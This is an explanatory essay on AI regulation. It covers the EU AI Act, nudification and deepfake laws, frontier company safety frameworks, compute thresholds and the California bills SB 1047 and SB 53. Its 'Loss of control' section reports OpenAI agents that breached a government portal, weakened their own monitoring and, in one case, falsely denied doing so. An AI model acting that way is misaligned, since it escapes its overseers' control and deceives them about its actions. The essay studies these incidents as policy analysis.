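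National governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021. The subject became urgent when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), officials began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, the day the duties to identify chatbots and label deepfakes took effect.

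Lawmakers also had to add a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to make the Act easier for businesses to follow. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, then produced sexual images of real people without their consent, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the global outrage that followed. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban to the amendments, which the EU's institutions agreed on in May.

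The European Commission's review of incidents, published two weeks after that agreement, confirmed the gap. The existing bans covered systems that push people into harmful behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting their weaknesses. They didn't cover nudification apps, which can harm victims without getting them to do anything.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps covers realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person made without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that officials asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported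 that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

The same amendments postponed the duties for the eight high-risk areas by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the EU published the new timetable nine days before the first of these duties were due to begin. The EU has therefore not yet applied its rules in the areas where its forecasts were best, so the rules cannot have prevented any harm there.

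### Election deepfakes

In 2019 Texas became the first American state to ban election deepfakes, making it a crime to publish a deceptive fake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California passed a law the same year that let candidates sue over deceptive audio or video published within 60 days of an election. No deepfake had disrupted an American election at the time, so both laws were anticipatory.

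Fakes of the kind lawmakers feared did appear. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The Texas law would not have covered the call, because it applied only to video.

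Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording seemed to capture an opposition leader discussing how to rig the vote. In October 2025 a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election, which she won easily. The European Commission found a significant number of political disinformation campaigns, most of them involving deepfakes, among the incidents it examined.

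The evidence that such fakes change election results is much weaker. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of the cases in a global collection were not meant to deceive. Some candidates used AI to translate their own speeches. The paper argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an actor or mislabelling an old video. Slovakia is the most plausible case of a fake changing a result, because the election was close and the recording appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

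Sexual deepfakes were already far more common than election deepfakes when the two states acted. In autumn 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, almost all of them made without the consent of the women shown. On the day he signed the election law, California's governor also signed a law letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Texas did not make sexual deepfakes a crime until 2023.

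Deepfake nudes have since become much more common. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child protection charity, one in 17 young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

An election deepfake works only if voters believe it, and candidates and journalists can correct it. But a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is false, so correcting or labelling it does little good. Lawmakers who thought of deepfakes mainly as lies, as the EU's did in 2021, were therefore likely to underestimate the harm of sexual ones. In May 2025, the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent.

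California tried to widen its election rules in 2024, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the new laws. One conflicted with Section 230, and the other restricted protected speech, the same reason courts had struck down the Communications Decency Act's ban on indecent material.

### What AI companies feared

The leading AI companies have published frameworks that name dangerous abilities their future models might have. Each company tests its new models for these abilities and promises to add safeguards or delay release if a model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did in May 2024. The frameworks are unusually clear forecasts, though they are not strictly advance rules, because a company can rewrite its own promises.

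*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with contributors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a similar list shortly before the first framework. It warned that models might help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, produce highly persuasive disinformation or evade human control. It added that the models of the time did not yet seem to have such dangerous abilities.

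**Biological weapons.** The best experiment so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

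The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It cannot rule out a moderate benefit, because only about nine people in the two groups completed the core tasks, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since then. In the *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

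There is no documented biological attack in which AI made the difference. That could be because the safeguards worked, so the fear stays unresolved.

The forecast about cyberattacks was more accurate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. In April 2026 the company let only selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model, to secure their own systems, because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws.

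Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

The total exaggerates the danger because software can become safer when a defender finds a flaw first, though someone still has to repair it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

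**Loss of control.** OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor, but the government did not learn of the breach until September.

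ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. On a small scale, these cases closely resemble what the 2023 forecasters described. The evidence is limited to what OpenAI chose to disclose, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is across the industry.

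### Chatbots and people in crisis

Neither the lawmakers nor the companies' frameworks dealt with people who turn to a chatbot when they are suicidal, delusional or lonely. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Both families sued the companies that made the chatbots.

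It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, because people already in crisis may use chatbots more. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was 1.2 million people a week, so even a small rate of bad answers would affect thousands.

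The EU's 2021 proposal would have required a chatbot to tell its users that it was a machine. That rule protects people from being fooled, but a user who knows that a chatbot is software can still depend on it. In its review of incidents, the European Commission acknowledged that most mental health chatbots would fall outside the high-risk list unless they counted as medical devices. It argued that the most harmful ones might break the bans on manipulation and exploitation, and decided to gather more evidence before changing the list.

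American states acted sooner. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, and New York began to require companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. All three laws responded to harm that had already been reported, so they were not anticipatory.

### Scoring the first AI rules

| Feared harm | Rule | Score | Reason |
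|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes of candidates deceive voters | Texas and California laws of 2019 | Hit | The Biden call in New Hampshire, though such fakes did less damage than many expected |
| Fakes change the result of an election | Texas law of 2019 | Unresolved | Slovakia is a possible case, but nobody has shown it |
| AI helps people make biological weapons | Company frameworks | Unresolved | No significant benefit to novices in 2025, but later models are much more capable |
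| AI helps people carry out cyberattacks | Company frameworks | Hit | Hackers used Claude to break into several organisations |
| AI systems escape their operators' control | Company frameworks | Hit | OpenAI's agents breached a government portal and weakened their own monitoring |

The three sets of rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Hit rate | Missed harms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal of 2021 | 7 of 11 (64%) | Sexual deepfakes, harm to users in crisis, AI-assisted hacking | 7 of 10 (70%) |
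| State election laws of 2019 | 1 of 2 (50%) | Sexual deepfakes | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Company frameworks | 2 of 3 (67%) | Harm to users in crisis, sexual deepfakes, fraud | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The EU's coverage is higher than for any of the six earlier technologies, partly because its officials listed so many uses and had already seen some of the harms. Its coverage would fall to 58% if copyright disputes and false information from chatbots counted as two more missed harms. California could fairly claim full coverage of deepfakes, since it dealt with sexual deepfakes in a separate law. The companies also had separate usage policies against fraud and sexual images, and reserved their frameworks for catastrophes.

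The companies' hit rate depends most on how the fears are worded. The frameworks were meant to prevent severe harm, and the cyberattacks and agent misbehaviour documented so far have been far less severe. If only a catastrophe counted as a hit, all three fears would be unresolved and the hit rate would fall from 67% to zero.

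## Which kinds of advance rules for AI would still work if the forecast is wrong?

The people who wrote the first AI rules missed sexual deepfakes and the danger chatbots pose to suicidal users, and whoever writes the next ones will probably miss something too. If a feared harm never comes, the best rule is one that cost little and is easy to remove. For a harm nobody expected, officials need a rule they can extend to cover it. Few kinds of rule work well in both cases.

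### Six kinds of rule

The earlier technologies provide an example of each main kind.

| Kind of rule | Past case | What happened when the forecast failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | The 1974 pause in gene splicing and Europe's halt on new GM crops | The pause ended after seven months, the halt after more than five years |
| Approval before release | EPA's approval of StarLink maize for animal feed only | The maize got into food, and EPA stopped granting approvals for feed alone |
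| Numerical threshold | The 40-bit limit on exported encryption | Officials lifted most limits in 2000, but the weak modes still endangered websites in 2015 |
| Conduct duty that names no technology | Europe's data protection directive of 1995 | Judges applied it to Google, a company that did not exist in 1995 |
| Duty to test and report | Berkeley's 2006 law on nanoparticles | The harm is still uncertain, and the law remains in force |
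| Guidelines with built-in revision | NIH's gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 | NIH began relaxing them within three years |

The two halts in the first row differed so much in length partly because only the 1974 pause came with a plan for ending it. The biologists who asked for that pause also called for an international meeting to decide what should follow. A few governments could prolong the European halt by blocking every new crop.

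Approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company, so the regulator does not have to predict every harm. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), argues that drug companies have a strong reason to comply because they cannot sell a drug without approval, whereas rich technology firms can budget for fines. But approval is a single decision, and many new drugs turn out to have dangers that their trials missed. The FDA can respond only because it keeps its power over drugs after approval.

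Numerical limits become outdated as technology changes. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a student article in the *Washington University Law Review*. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed 12 to 14 tons, but the same limits applied to light motor cars until 1896. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from an American think tank, argues that officials limited speed because they already knew the danger of runaway horses, although a trained driver has more control over a car than over a horse. The limits on exported encryption also did damage for longer than anyone expected. In 2023 researchers found weaknesses in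 a radio system that emergency services use, and Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, links them to the same practice of building weaker encryption for export.

Conduct duties last longest, because they regulate what people do with a technology. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recommends this approach, noting that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. The essay predates ChatGPT and wrongly plays down the speed of research on human-like AI, but its advice still holds because it does not depend on that speed.

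Rules this flexible are also vague. An American law of 1838 required steamboats to carry "suitable" lifeboats, and inspectors interpreted the word as they liked. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York in 1852, it had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and at least 70 people died. Congress then wrote detailed standards, but local officials still enforced them unevenly. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service that could write its own safety rules, and according to Lindsey, steamboat safety never again needed a major reform.

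That service could revise its rules without waiting for Congress, as NIH could. The European Union is trying a smaller version of this idea. *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* recommends pilot rules and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision, because small failures do little damage and officials learn from them quickly.

### What seems to separate good aim from bad

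Regulators usually targeted harms more accurately when someone could already explain how the harm would happen. Entomologists had a mathematical model of insect resistance, and pilots knew how hitting a bird damages an aircraft. By contrast, the fear that gut bacteria would spread cancer depended on several steps that nobody had observed. Nanotubes are a partial exception, because scientists understood the comparison with asbestos well but still cannot tell whether workers will fall ill.

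Rule-makers also anticipated accidents and careless organisations better than malice. Only three of the 29 harms they feared involved malice: strangers contacting children, criminals escaping wiretaps, and private spying with drones. Among the 14 harms they missed, leaving out the Soviet weapons programme, at least five involved malice: theft of genetic data, online fraud, disinformation, prison smuggling and drone attacks.

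The third difference is whether an agency had power over the harm that occurred. The EPA could require refuges for Bt crops, but the USDA could not act on resistant weeds. Congress gave nobody the power to stop life insurers from using genetic tests.

These inferences come from six technologies and were drawn after the results were known, so some of the patterns may be coincidental. The officials who regulated encryption correctly foresaw from the start that criminals and spies would use it, yet their rule still did more visible harm than good.

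If the pattern holds, discrimination by hiring software is a promising target for an AI rule, because people understand how it happens and the US already has an agency that handles it. Fraud and hacking are well understood too, but the people who commit them will ignore the rules. Loss of control over AI is the hardest case, since experts disagree about how it would happen and no established agency is responsible for it.

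*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) notes that federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector that might use AI, and argues that relying on their powers is the most effective approach. This makes sense for an AI system in an aircraft, which the FAA knows how to inspect. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single sector. Three agencies shared responsibility for GM crops, but none was clearly responsible for herbicide-resistant weeds.

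### Comparisons with older technologies

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that none is a perfect match. The right precedent depends on what kind of AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on physical things that inspectors can track, something like the international system for nuclear material could work. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a better guide. If it poses little risk, the internet is a better guide. Vermeer advises caution about copying the encryption rules.

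Rules that control physical things are the most likely to still work if the forecast is wrong. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Vermeer notes that controls concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, which are easier to monitor than knowledge. An AI model is an easily copied file, so the nearest physical equivalent is the specialised chips that companies use to train it.

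Vermeer's report counts a case as a failure when somebody breaches the controls and a bad outcome follows, so its verdicts don't measure foresight. By that standard, the 1975 Asilomar conference was a success because scientists followed its rules, even though the dangers they feared most turned out not to be real. A rule aimed at the wrong harm could never count as a failure this way. Vermeer also chose the four technologies mainly because people were already proposing them as models for AI.

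Susan Dudley's *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2024) draws "preliminary lessons" from commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. All three grew into huge industries, so the comparison leaves out any technology that early rules killed. The set of six technologies scored earlier has the same bias.

One way to prevent cherry-picking is to search for cases systematically. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched every US federal agency, and their candidates include the EPA, the Federal Reserve and the office that licenses commercial space launches. This method cannot find foreign laws or moratoriums by scientists.

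Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, object to regulating AI by analogy. They think that treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure has produced overlapping and contradictory rules, a problem they call the "analogy trap". Lawmakers can hardly avoid comparisons, but they can check whether AI has an equivalent of the feature that made an old rule work, such as uranium that inspectors can count.

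### What a compute threshold stands in for

Training an AI model takes many simple calculations, called operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and California's in about 116.

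Lawmakers use the number of operations needed to train a model as a sign of what it can do, and so of how much damage it might cause. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a company knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy. The threshold also spares most small firms, since few can afford that much computing.

Both links are weak. Lindsey cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 3% of California's threshold and less than a third of the EU's. On one benchmark, it still outscored models that had been among the best a few months earlier. A small model trained only on dangerous material could also fall below the thresholds.

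Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that computing power is a poor measure of risk. They defend using it because governments cannot yet evaluate AI systems well, so there may be no better measure. They also think mistakes matter little if exceeding a computing-power threshold only means registering a model, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

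That is true of harmless models above the threshold. It does nothing about dangerous models below it, which will become more common as training becomes more efficient. The EU has partly prepared for this, since the Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. A company can also argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. The encryption limits lacked this flexibility and determined what companies could sell.

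### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill about the most powerful AI models. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
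| Main duties | Assess risks, add safeguards and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents |
| A model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | The company may not release it | The company must disclose its assessment |
| Revision | Officials could change the computing limit from 2027, but not lower the $100 million one | A state department reviews the definitions every year and advises lawmakers |

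Lindsey shows that SB 1047's double threshold, which covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, would quickly have become less effective. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, a model would need more than three times as many operations to reach $100 million, so the bill would have covered fewer models as they became cheaper to build. An early draft also covered any model that performed as well as those above the thresholds, but lawmakers removed that clause under political pressure.

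SB 53 fixes part of this by no longer using training cost as a criterion. It does not address Newsom's other complaint about SB 1047, that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one.

Lindsey criticizes SB 1047 for leaving too many details for later, like the steamboat law of 1838, and for defining its terms too rigidly, like the Red Flag Act. Fixing one of these problems could make the other worse, but an agency with the knowledge and power to revise its own rules would address both. Neither California law creates an agency as strong as the steamboat inspectors, although SB 1047 would have set up a supervisory board.

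The two laws also fail differently. If the feared catastrophes are not a real danger, SB 1047 could have kept useful models off the market, while SB 53 only makes companies file some reports. If the danger is real, SB 53 relies on companies to notice it and hold back, and the state may hear about it only after an incident.

### A hard limit for a regulator who knows less than the company

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns about a technology's dangers while developing it, and a regulator that doesn't know what the company will learn or how fast. In this model, the rule that gives the best result in the worst case is a fixed fee and a hard limit on development. The company pays the same amount however far it goes, but must stop at the limit whatever it believes about the dangers.

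Suppose a new AI system is 80% likely to be safe, and a company can develop it to any level up to 100. For each level, the company gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 1 if it is dangerous. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but a dangerous system also does extra damage equal to a tenth of the square of the level. The public therefore loses 37.5 if a dangerous system is developed to level 15 and 1,100 if it is developed to level 100.

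The company expects to earn 0.6 per level (0.8 − 0.2), so without a rule it goes to level 100. The public's expected gain is highest at level 15, so the limit should be set there if the regulator cares little about the revenue from the fee. If the company runs a safety test at level 5 and stops when it finds a danger, the public's expected gain depends on how good the test is.

| What the test detects | No limit | Limit at level 15 |
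|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −140 | 4.5 |
| Half of dangerous systems | −31 | 7.5 |
| Every dangerous system | 78.5 | 10.5 |

In the middle row, a passed test raises the company's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 89%. That is enough for the company to go on to level 100, but not for the public, which would bear most of the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism", and the limit protects against it.

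A tax on each level works badly here. If the test detects nothing, a tax of 0.5 leaves a profit of 0.1 per level, so the company still goes to level 100. A tax of 0.7 stops it from starting.

The last row shows that with a perfect test, the limit makes the public give up most of the benefit. To address this, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit that changes as the regulator learns, but only in response to the regulator's own evidence, because the company has a reason to exaggerate safety.

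Under this model, officials still need a forecast to set the limit. In the same example, the best limit is level 90 if the system is 95% likely to be safe, and level 2.5 if it is 60% likely. The rule protects the public when officials misjudge what a company will learn, but not when they misjudge the danger. Officials must also be able to measure the level of development. For AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest measuring it by the number of operations used in training, which would turn a compute threshold into a ceiling. The EU and California use their compute thresholds only to decide who has extra duties.

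### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to argue for starting with transparency laws such as SB 53, which would produce the evidence for stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objected that this was too slow given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI was only one or two years away.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes much further. It outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

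Most of these measures would still work fairly well if the forecast were wrong. Evaluators inside a company can notice a danger that nobody listed, and Lindsey recommends a similar arrangement, modelled on the inspectors based at American nuclear plants. The wait would cause only a limited delay. Even if it held up all of a company's work, a company that would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months would produce one every eight or nine. The power to block training depends most on foresight, because officials would have to recognise a dangerous project before it had produced anything to test.

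*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Lindsey describes a precedent from 1906, when the largest American meatpackers came to support federal inspection once taxpayers were going to pay for it, and the rules weighed more heavily on their smaller rivals. The charge fits costly testing rules better than the wait, which would mostly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. But the wait would not bind a developer in a country without the law.

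### Wait for evidence, act before it or build resilience?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks. The gene-splicing and GM food alarms and the Red Flag Act give this view some support.

The best objection is that evidence does not become available on its own. Casper and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes only rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 28% per flight.

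Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose, and they compare such calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The ties are a good reason to check the article's argument, but they do not make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how developers work, much as a ban on an ingredient differs from a nutrition label. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them, while the United Kingdom and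 the United States had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

Companies will not document risks on their own. Lawyers often advise engineers not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. A legal duty to keep records removes the advantage of staying silent.

The best objection to requiring risk frameworks by law is that companies assess the risks they have already thought of. Their 2023 frameworks left out harm to users in crisis, so a law requiring them would not have made companies look for it. Incident reports are a better defence because they can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, but only after it has hurt someone.

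**Building resilience.** In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for many defences at once. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. Bommasani and Narayanan also signed the 2024 article on evidence, so the two positions are close. The 2026 paper builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt.

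Resilience is attractive when forecasts are poor. Better drone detection, for example, would have helped Gatwick in 2018, even though regulators had not foreseen airport closures when they wrote the early drone rules.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that AI may be very different from ordinary technologies. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, resilience has a problem, because the slow organisations that delay AI's effects also have to build the defences, while a criminal can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. In VulnCheck's review, for instance, most of the software flaws that Anthropic had reported were still not marked as fixed.
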